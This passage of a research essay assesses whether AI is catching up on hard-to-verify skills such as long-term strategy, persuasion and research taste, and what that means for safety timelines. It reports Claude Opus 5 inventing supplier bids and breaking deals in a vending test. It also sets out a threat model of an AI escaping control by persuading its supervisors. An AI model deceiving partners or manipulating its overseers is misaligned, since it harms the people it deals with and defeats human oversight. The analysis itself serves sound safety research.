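On the current evidence, AI with mediocre taste can probably about double the pace of progress on benchmarks when skilled people direct it. There is much less evidence that it could keep up that pace without them. Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would choose it over the best human research team working without AI. In a debate that Patel recorded in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion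 that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### How faster research would change the other delays

The speed of AI research matters more than any single dangerous skill because it affects when all of them arrive. In the invented example, safety work was ready in month 32 and AI learned strategy in month 36, so route B had a margin of +4 months. Suppose AI research doubles in speed from month 12, and progress on strategy speeds up as much as everything else. The remaining 24 months of progress then take 12, and route B opens in month 24.

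If safety work also goes twice as fast, it is ready in month 22, and the margin shrinks from +4 months to +2 months. If safety work does not speed up, the margin falls to −8 months. Route A, which needs only checkable skills, opens in month 15 instead of month 18.

AI systems may not learn strategy that much faster, however, because the results of real plans would still come slowly. If AI research improves only checkable skills, route A still opens in month 15 and route B stays closed until month 36. AI systems would learn strategy sooner only if researchers found a way to teach it without waiting to see how real plans turn out.

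## Can AI be trained to plan strategically over months or years?

Developers can have AI practice strategy, mainly in games and simulated businesses, without waiting for real plans to finish. The best models now run some simulated businesses better than simple fixed rules do. But there is not yet good evidence that practice in a simulation makes a model better at long-term planning among real people.

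Strategic planning means choosing a course of action over a long period and revising it as other people react. If a shop cuts its prices, a competitor may cut its own the next week, and suppliers may start asking for payment in advance. A plan that looked good in January can be bad by June, partly because of what the planner did.

### Few results, and late ones

A model that does ten-minute tasks nonstop gets 52,560 results in a year, while a model that runs a one-year venture gets one. A developer could run a thousand ventures at once, but all the results would arrive at the end of the year, so the model could use their lessons only in the next round. DeepSeek's mathematics training took 10,400 steps, each starting from the model produced by the previous step, so the same training would take 10,400 years at one step a year.

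Each late result also covers a large number of decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler that a model runs for 90 days, taking up to 60 actions each morning. A single profit figure may therefore reflect as many as 5,400 actions. If the business loses money, the cause might be an order on day 10, a short delivery on day 40 or bad luck. Researchers call the difficulty of identifying which decisions caused a result the credit assignment problem. DeepSeek's method gives every choice in an attempt the same score, so it would discourage the good decisions in a failed quarter along with the bad ones. These errors average out when a model trains on millions of attempts, but not when it has only a handful.

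A planner's own choices can also hide the evidence it needs. In the wholesaler simulation, when stock runs out, sales records do not show how much more customers would have bought. Restaurants that receive short deliveries reduce their orders weeks later, when the cause is easy to miss.

### Practice in games

Games shorten the wait for results because a computer can play a whole campaign quickly and start again. In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate, then reveal their troop movements simultaneously. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, an AI system from 2022, played a version that forbids talking. It often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and seized others that were easier to defend. One experienced player thought that people could improve their average results by copying one of its strategies.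 Practice can therefore teach a machine good strategy in a game with fixed rules. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) showed that general language models can now play the full game, including the negotiations, without special training.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared AI models with people in a simpler game of conquest. Each of the four players has a secret objective and can make private deals that nobody has to keep. Forty university students and staff played 82 games against AI opponents and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% and six models averaged 22.0%. The volunteers were not expert negotiators, and Gemini played against other AI models, so the result does not show that it would beat people.

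Some of the weaker models' trouble seems to have come from being too agreeable and too honest. The human players accepted 56% of their deals without a counteroffer, while Gemini accepted 80%. When the researchers told the models to deceive opponents where necessary, their average win rate over a larger set of games rose from 22.2% to 32.7% without any additional training.

A good negotiator also needs to make deals that turn out well. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) had AI models negotiate tariffs and trade for six simulated countries, then carried out the agreements and measured the economic effects. A model that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 out of 100 on economic health. A system that kept notes on how earlier deals had worked out scored 68.8. Its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 rounds, without any change to the model's parameters. Written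 lessons can therefore help a model learn from far fewer results than DeepSeek's training needed, at least while the rules stay the same.

Real opponents differ in ways that a game may leave out. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In that study, models were more aggressive than national security experts and failed to account for differences between opponents. Those models are old, but a newer one that had practised only against copies of itself could have the same weakness.

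### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses add money, customers and changing conditions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each model a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a coffee roaster that trades with five other firms, all run by AI. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has models run vending machines for a simulated year.

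| Simulated business | Length | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 500 days | $12.6 million in cash (best of three runs) | $15.8 million for a program with simple rules |
| Produce wholesaler | 90 days | $7,749 average profit | $6,412 for a fixed buying rule, $10,795 for a program based on wholesalers' practices |
| Coffee roaster | 90 days | $15,925 average profit | $3,163 for a program with simple rules |
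| Vending machines | One year | $11,182 average balance | About $63,000 for a strong human strategy (estimate) |

The comparisons are not equally demanding. Chen and colleagues chose the software company's rules by testing many versions in the same simulation, which gave the program a kind of practice the models did not have. The vending figures come from two sources and may not be exactly comparable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the AI result from a run with rival agents, while Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* attributes the human figure to an Andon Labs estimate for the benchmark's second version.

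The best models are also unreliable. Claude Fable 5 earned the $12.6 million in one run of the software company and went bankrupt in another. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. In a 50-day version, no model Chen and colleagues tested ended with more cash than it started with. They conclude that models struggle to coordinate decisions even over a short period. However, a well-run new company can also lose money for 50 days.

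Models often identify a delayed effect without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which customers who received short deliveries later ordered less. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 (3.7%). By day 10 of one run, Gemini 4 Argon had identified that four unprotected customers had halved their orders while two protected ones had not, and it protected those four that morning. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall to outside demand on day 33 and did not act until day 71. The percentages somewhat understate the models' performance, because some had protected most customers early on and had little left to change.

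*RetailBench* (2026) found similar failures in a simulated shop, where models gathered too little evidence, made superficial decisions and did not follow a consistent long-term policy.

A business simulation is easiest to score when it leaves out much of what makes business hard. *Business Arena* (2026) calls this trade-off between realism and ease of evaluation the central tension in business simulations. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that it may accept promises no real supplier would believe. Their own simulation uses explicit rules for nearly everything instead. But they had no reliable way to judge a new product idea, so the simulation reduces the product to a single number for quality. It also leaves out fundraising and legal compliance.

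Cheating may also be more profitable in a simulation than in real life. In the vending test, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real business that did this might lose its suppliers or end up in court. Training on simulated profit could therefore teach a model tactics that fail once people have time to discover the cheating, or tactics that work because people don't have that time.

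Real customers have caused trouble for an AI shopkeeper before. Futurism describes an experiment in which an AI with $1,000 ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Models have improved a lot since then, but the staff could make any request they liked, unlike simulated customers that follow a demand formula.

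### Breaking a long plan into short tasks

A developer can get more frequent feedback by rewarding each small decision. Bansal and colleagues tried this by scoring how well a model restocked individual products. Its daily scores rose, but its 90-day profit fell. Each day's orders affect later ones through delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash, so decisions that score well individually can still form a bad plan.

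They then tried starting late in the quarter. The simulator restored a business saved between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, continued from there four times. A continuation earned 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. If only one of the four succeeded, training gave it a weight of +3 and each of the others −1. Everything before the restart was identical, so any difference in profit had to come from the last 5 to 30 days.

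The model's average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 on a simulated business it had not trained on. The standard error of the difference was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. But the model did become more consistent, withdrawing protection from customers about once per quarter instead of 5.8 times and losing more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters instead of three. The reported training used only 64 continuations, compared with DeepSeek's five million attempts, so the results provide little evidence about what large-scale practice could achieve.

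Real companies cannot be restarted this way. Restarting from a late point also gives the model no practice at the early decisions that put the business in that position.

### Forecasting questions

Planning depends on predicting what will happen, and predictions are much easier to score than plans. Developers have a large supply of past questions with known answers, such as whether a company filed to go public by a certain date. AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in spring 2026, a team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the 2026 tournament.

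ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been exceptionally accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected this for around November.

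The human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing them with newer AI forecasts, and the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that some of the questions come from prediction markets and that forecasters receive the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that reliably beat the price. A model may also have seen the answer to a past question, and *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that claims of parity have not yet ruled this out. Metaculus reduced that risk by asking about events that had not happened yet.

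A model could score perfectly on such questions and still be a poor planner. Forecasting whether a rival will cut its prices requires one probability, but a planner must think of the actions it could take first and estimate how likely the price cut is after each one. It will then see the result of only the action it chooses.

### Learning from real money

A developer could avoid the weaknesses of simulations by training on real results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes three goals that a developer could train an AI to pursue, from the safest to the most direct:

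1. Increase the value of a virtual trading wallet.
2. Increase the value of a real trading wallet.
3. Increase the value of a company by any legal means.

A virtual wallet can use real prices and produce a score every day, but its trades do not affect the market, so nobody reacts to them. With a real wallet, other traders can react, and the developer can lose money. Raising a company's value is the closest of the three to strategic planning because it depends on staff, customers, rivals and regulators, but results come slowly and a bad attempt can harm many people. According to the note, an irresponsible company might still get "several bits" of feedback at this stage, roughly the answers to several yes-or-no questions. That could help someone choose between a few versions of a model, but it is far too little for the kind of training DeepSeek used.

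The note also suggests that sparse rewards affect alignment and capabilities research more equally than dangerous tests do. If so, long waits for results could greatly slow AI's progress in strategic planning but give safety work little extra time.

Real-money deals give useful feedback sooner when they are small. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that employees with weaker models did not realize they were getting worse deals. Better models got better results in a real market, but AI negotiated for both sides and the experiment lasted only a week.

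### Does strategy need its own training?

Those who expect AI to remain slow to improve at strategy can argue that long plans produce little feedback and that every substitute for that feedback is weak. They can add that a model carrying out a plan cannot easily check its own work, because a strategic mistake may take months to appear and then have several possible causes. This puts much of strategy in Greenblatt's middle tier at best.

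The opposing argument is that a model may need very little training on year-long plans if programming and other short tasks can teach it to notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause and change course. People with these habits can manage projects unlike any before them, and they reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. Human success is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, because people bring decades of experience with other people to a new project. Many ventures also fail, and we hear mostly about the founders who succeed.

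The results on simulated businesses give some support to the second view. In the software company simulation, Claude Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million and Fable 5's with $12.6 million. We would expect this pattern if general improvements carried over to strategy, although developers may also have trained the newer models on similar simulations without saying so. The wholesaler results help explain how skills could carry over. Models that had worked out why customers were leaving still failed to act, and a developer could teach them to follow through without waiting years for results.

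But general skill has not fully carried over to long-term planning. Models that can complete months of programming work still did worse than a fixed buying rule in 13 of 16 cases. The evidence best fits a shrinking lag, and we cannot tell from the feedback arithmetic alone how long it will last.

### What would count as transfer to the real world?

A convincing test would take two copies of the same model and train only one in simulations. Both copies would then plan real projects involving people neither had met, for long enough that rivals and partners could learn how the model behaved and change their own plans. The researchers would choose a measure of success in advance, such as profit after a year rather than the number of agreements reached. They would also compare both copies with skilled people doing the same work, to see whether any improvement mattered.

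None of the experiments so far comes close to showing that AI can be trained to plan strategically over months or years. Bansal and colleagues tested their trained model on an unfamiliar business, but that business ran on the same simulator used in training and had the same kinds of customers. The conquest game included human players, but each game was short and the models had no special training.

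The test would also face the problem it was meant to study, because feedback on long projects is slow and noisy. As an invented example, suppose 20% of projects succeed when the untrained copy plans them and 30% when the trained copy does. Researchers would need about 290 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to wait a year for the results. A developer could train and release several new models in that time, so AI might become good at real-world strategy well before anyone had measured it.

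## Is persuasion hard to verify if its effects can be measured?

Some effects of persuasion are easy to measure. A researcher can find out in under half an hour whether a conversation changed what someone says about a policy, and can repeat the test with thousands of people. An AI can therefore practise changing opinions far more easily than it can practise running a company for a year. It is much harder to tell whether a new opinion will last, or whether an AI could talk a particular official into acting against their own interests.

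### How to score an argument

Persuasion looks like a matter of judgement because people usually judge how persuasive an argument is by reading it, which they do badly. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how much it changes people's views. They criticise OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly by such impressions.

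Researchers get a better score by measuring the audience. They ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then ask again. A control group chats about something unrelated. If the two groups started out equal and agreement averages 55 after the persuasive conversations and 45 after the neutral ones, the effect is 10 points.

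This score meets several of Wei's conditions. People have little room to dispute a number, and developers can run many conversations at once and use the score to rank attempts instead of only passing or failing them. Each new participant also gives the model a fresh start, which Karpathy's list requires. But a conversation takes minutes instead of seconds, and one person's answer may shift for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a developer needs many conversations to learn which replies work.

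### Training on the scores

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected such data for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change the other person's view. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

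This method leaves the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. A developer could also use the predicted scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the chatbot itself learned to write higher-scoring replies. Getting the rewards from live participants instead would cost £14 million for five million 14-minute conversations at £12 an hour, roughly as many conversations as DeepSeek's attempts, and few recruitment services could supply that many people. A reward model can score any number of replies without participants. However, it may have blind spots, like the AI judges of Python code, and a chatbot trained heavily on its scores could learn to exploit them.

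Selecting replies this way made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to copy the most successful conversations made no significant difference.

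Making models bigger increased persuasion less than some kinds of training did. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), while two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

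The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. The share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer version was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

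Scoring a model on whether it changes people's minds does not reward truthfulness. Developers can partly correct for this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. The models became much worse at promoting one when told to say only accurate things, but someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave that instruction out.

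### AI against debaters and canvassers

In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. By March 2026, newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people.

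In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The more skilled human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

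The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
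| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. So the experiments do not show that AI finds better arguments than a champion debater or understands people better. Its advantage might be much smaller in a spoken conversation, where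 nobody can take in 294 words at once.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0).

### Eight weeks of covert argument

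All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

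Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. With three equal groups, a simple comparison of two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the covert effect could easily be zero. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. The gap between the covert and open effects is far too large to be chance.

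Openness may not be the main reason for the gap. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when the subject came up, which may have been rare, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

Covert persuasion can work well when people have no firm opinion. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people used a search engine or a chatbot to pick a book from a large catalogue. They did not know that the researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled how often people chose those books. A shop using such a chatbot would get a score from every sale, without surveying anyone.

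### Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

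Effects last better over a few weeks. In the 2025 study with 707 issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, about the same share as for a video of a human advocate.

A developer who wanted to train a model to make lasting changes to people's beliefs would have to wait months for each round of scores. Each round would also need many more people, because the number needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting 12.9. Training on immediate reactions might be an adequate shortcut, since the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the human persuaders. Nobody has shown whether repeated open conversations would add up to a larger lasting change.

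Small actions are easier to score than beliefs because a website records a signature or a donation immediately. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

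However, the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although 15 is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, and got extra signatures mainly from people who already agreed. A model trained only to change stated opinions could therefore be mediocre at getting people to act.

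Persuading people to take actions that could contribute to a catastrophe is much harder to practise. Suppose an AI needed an engineer to copy secret files or an official to ignore a warning. Nearly every attempt would fail, leaving the AI little to learn from, and realistic tests would be unsafe. A developer could use actors or simulated employees instead, but they would not be risking their jobs or a prison sentence.

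### Attention

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. The researchers estimated that, including the cost of reaching voters, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

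Campaigns tried chatbots in the 2026 American midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, and less informative than the low reply rate, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

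Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to check whether AI's progress extends to fuzzy tasks, and concludes that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. But this failure may have little to do with how well AI argues, since voters can ignore messages from human canvassers too. A campaign could train a model to get more replies, because each reply is a clear measure of success, but it would still be competing with everyone else who wanted the same people's time. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people who see a message matters more than its effect on each of them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also considers getting attention harder than persuading.

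Firm loyalties also limit persuasion. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of typical political advertisements, but less than half of what chatbots often achieve on policy questions. Most people who move that far towards a candidate will still vote for the other one. Limited attention and firm loyalties currently do more to stop chatbots from changing elections than any lack of skill at arguing.

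### Winning over particular people

An AI that wanted to escape human control might need to persuade only a few people with the right access, such as the staff who supervise it, rather than the public. Average effects are weak evidence of whether it could persuade any one of them. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI therefore failed to persuade about half of these participants, even though they were willing to listen and had nothing at stake.

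An AI is more likely to succeed if it only needs to persuade one of several people. Suppose it has a 5% chance of persuading each of 20 employees. If the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of persuading at least one. The attempts might not be independent, because the first employee to report one would put the others on guard.

Inattention protects people who supervise an AI less than it protects voters, because supervisors already read a lot of what the AI writes. Their main protection is distrust, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The topics were minor, such as the best time of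 day to exercise. On immigration, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that called itself human and one that admitted to being an AI.

An AI could also build trust over time. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulation of a scam in which the criminal befriends a victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked. Real scammers could score their chatbots by the money they bring in, so this kind of persuasion may improve without help from researchers.

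The eight-week experiment is somewhat reassuring because regular use of a chatbot gave it very little covert influence over political views. But covert persuasion did work on people choosing books. An engineer who asks an AI whether a test result looks normal may have no firm view to defend, which would make the engineer more like someone choosing a book than someone discussing economic policy.

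## Are hard-to-verify skills catching up?

AI is getting better at hard-to-verify tasks, but nobody has established whether it is improving as fast at them as at checkable ones. It has improved quickly at forecasting and persuasion, and people can score the results of both. For skills such as deciding which research is worth doing, the few measurements disagree, sometimes because of the unit the researchers chose.

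Three questions are easy to confuse: whether hard-to-verify skills are improving, whether they are improving as fast as easy-to-verify skills, and whether the delay between the two is getting shorter. Hard-to-verify skills can improve every year and still fall further behind. The delay can also shrink without either kind of skill gaining on the other, if both start improving faster.

### Level gaps and rate gaps

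Suppose a dangerous plan needs 100 points of skill at both coding and strategy, and AI now has 60 points at coding and 40 at strategy. That 20-point difference is a level gap. If strategy also improves more slowly than coding, there is a rate gap as well. The table shows how long strategy would hold up the plan at different speeds. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Coding gains per month | Strategy gains per month | Coding reaches 100 | Strategy reaches 100 | Delay |
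|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Month 10 | Month 15 | 5 months |
| 4 | 2 | Month 10 | Month 30 | 20 months |
| 4 | 5 | Month 10 | Month 12 | 2 months |
| 8 | 8 | Month 5 | Month 7.5 | 2.5 months |

If AI improves at strategy and coding at the same steady rate, its strategy score is always where its coding score was five months earlier, but if strategy improves more slowly, the delay grows with every extra point the plan requires. Knowing that today's AI is much worse at strategy than at coding therefore isn't enough to tell whether the delay gives safety work 2 more months or 20.

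In the last row, AI research is twice as fast, which halves the delay even though strategy is still 20 points behind. But if only coding had sped up, from 4 points a month to 8, the delay would have doubled from 5 months to 10. So it matters that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks.

### Reasons to expect a lasting gap

In his April 2026 article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that AI systems had quite bad taste and judgement in many fields, and that both were improving substantially more slowly than general skill at acting as an agent. He used "taste" to mean making good decisions when the right answer isn't obvious. In his experience, these weaknesses were often what held AI back on software projects without a precise specification.

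His tentative explanation is that a model acquires taste in a field either from reinforcement learning in that field or from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. He doesn't think taste currently transfers well between fields. In fields without heavy reinforcement learning, taste would therefore improve mostly through pretraining, which he thinks advances perhaps 2 to 3 times more slowly than AI overall. If strategy in the example improved 2 to 3 times more slowly than coding, the delay would be 20 to 35 months.

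Greenblatt based this on his own experience and did not measure it. He also thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, in which case taste could improve rapidly too.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an April update to its investors, makes a similar forecast. Elicit, which builds AI tools for research, did not expect models' special strength at easy-to-verify tasks to change rapidly. It expected the next generation to be somewhat better at hard-to-verify tasks, mainly because of larger pretraining runs. It thought Claude Mythos was weak at working out which strategies would succeed when the model couldn't easily check. Elicit's business would benefit from a lasting gap between the two kinds of task, because it sells ways to make hard-to-verify work easier to check.

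Greenblatt's estimates implied that AI's time horizon was 40 to 60 times longer on checkable software projects than on typical tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon on typical tasks doubles every four months, as it has on METR's tasks, it will take roughly 21 to 24 months to reach the length he estimated for checkable projects. Typical tasks mix engineering with judgement, so the delay for pure judgement could be longer.

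In the same article, Greenblatt did not think the gap between typical company tasks and METR's tasks was growing rapidly, so AI performance on ordinary work seemed to be roughly keeping pace with performance on METR's mixed set. However, he expected performance on checkable projects to pull further ahead of both, because a model that can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working for almost any length of time, which makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. He predicted a horizon of years to decades on such projects by the end of 2026.

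METR's latest tests confirm that AI is still worse at hard-to-verify tasks than at easy-to-verify ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR added in November to test judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. These results describe AI at one moment, so they can't show how fast the gap is changing.

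ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much time a rate gap could buy in AI research. His model separates two kinds of research taste. One is choosing small experiments whose gains will survive at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is choosing measures that reflect what the company really wants, such as a model that is useful outside the laboratory. This is much harder to check, because a model can score well on a poor measure.

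A model ronbodkin published in November 2026 predicts that AI will start to outperform top human experts in June 2027 if easy-to-check and hard-to-check taste improve equally fast. If the hard-to-check kind improves only a sixth as fast, the predicted date is 20 months later, in February 2029. That makes the wait from publication about four times as long, not six, partly because the model defines both rates per year of progress at the 2025 pace. When AI research speeds up, even the slower kind of taste improves faster in calendar time. The sixfold difference is an assumption nobody has measured, but the model is useful for showing how much the date depends on it.

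### Do all skills follow the same curve?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that hard-to-verify skills have been catching up. It wrote that every capability it can measure has "so far followed the same curve", including less tangible ones such as code quality. It suggested that research taste might be another skill that AI fails at for a while and then masters, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

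Its main figure comes from records of staff working with Claude. On the most open-ended engineering tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Many staff also thought that Claude's code had been worse than human-written code in late 2025 and was now about as good.

Both findings count against the idea that AI isn't getting better at messy work. But a task can be open-ended and still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and nobody knew why. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause. The engineer didn't know beforehand what the answer would look like, but it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed.

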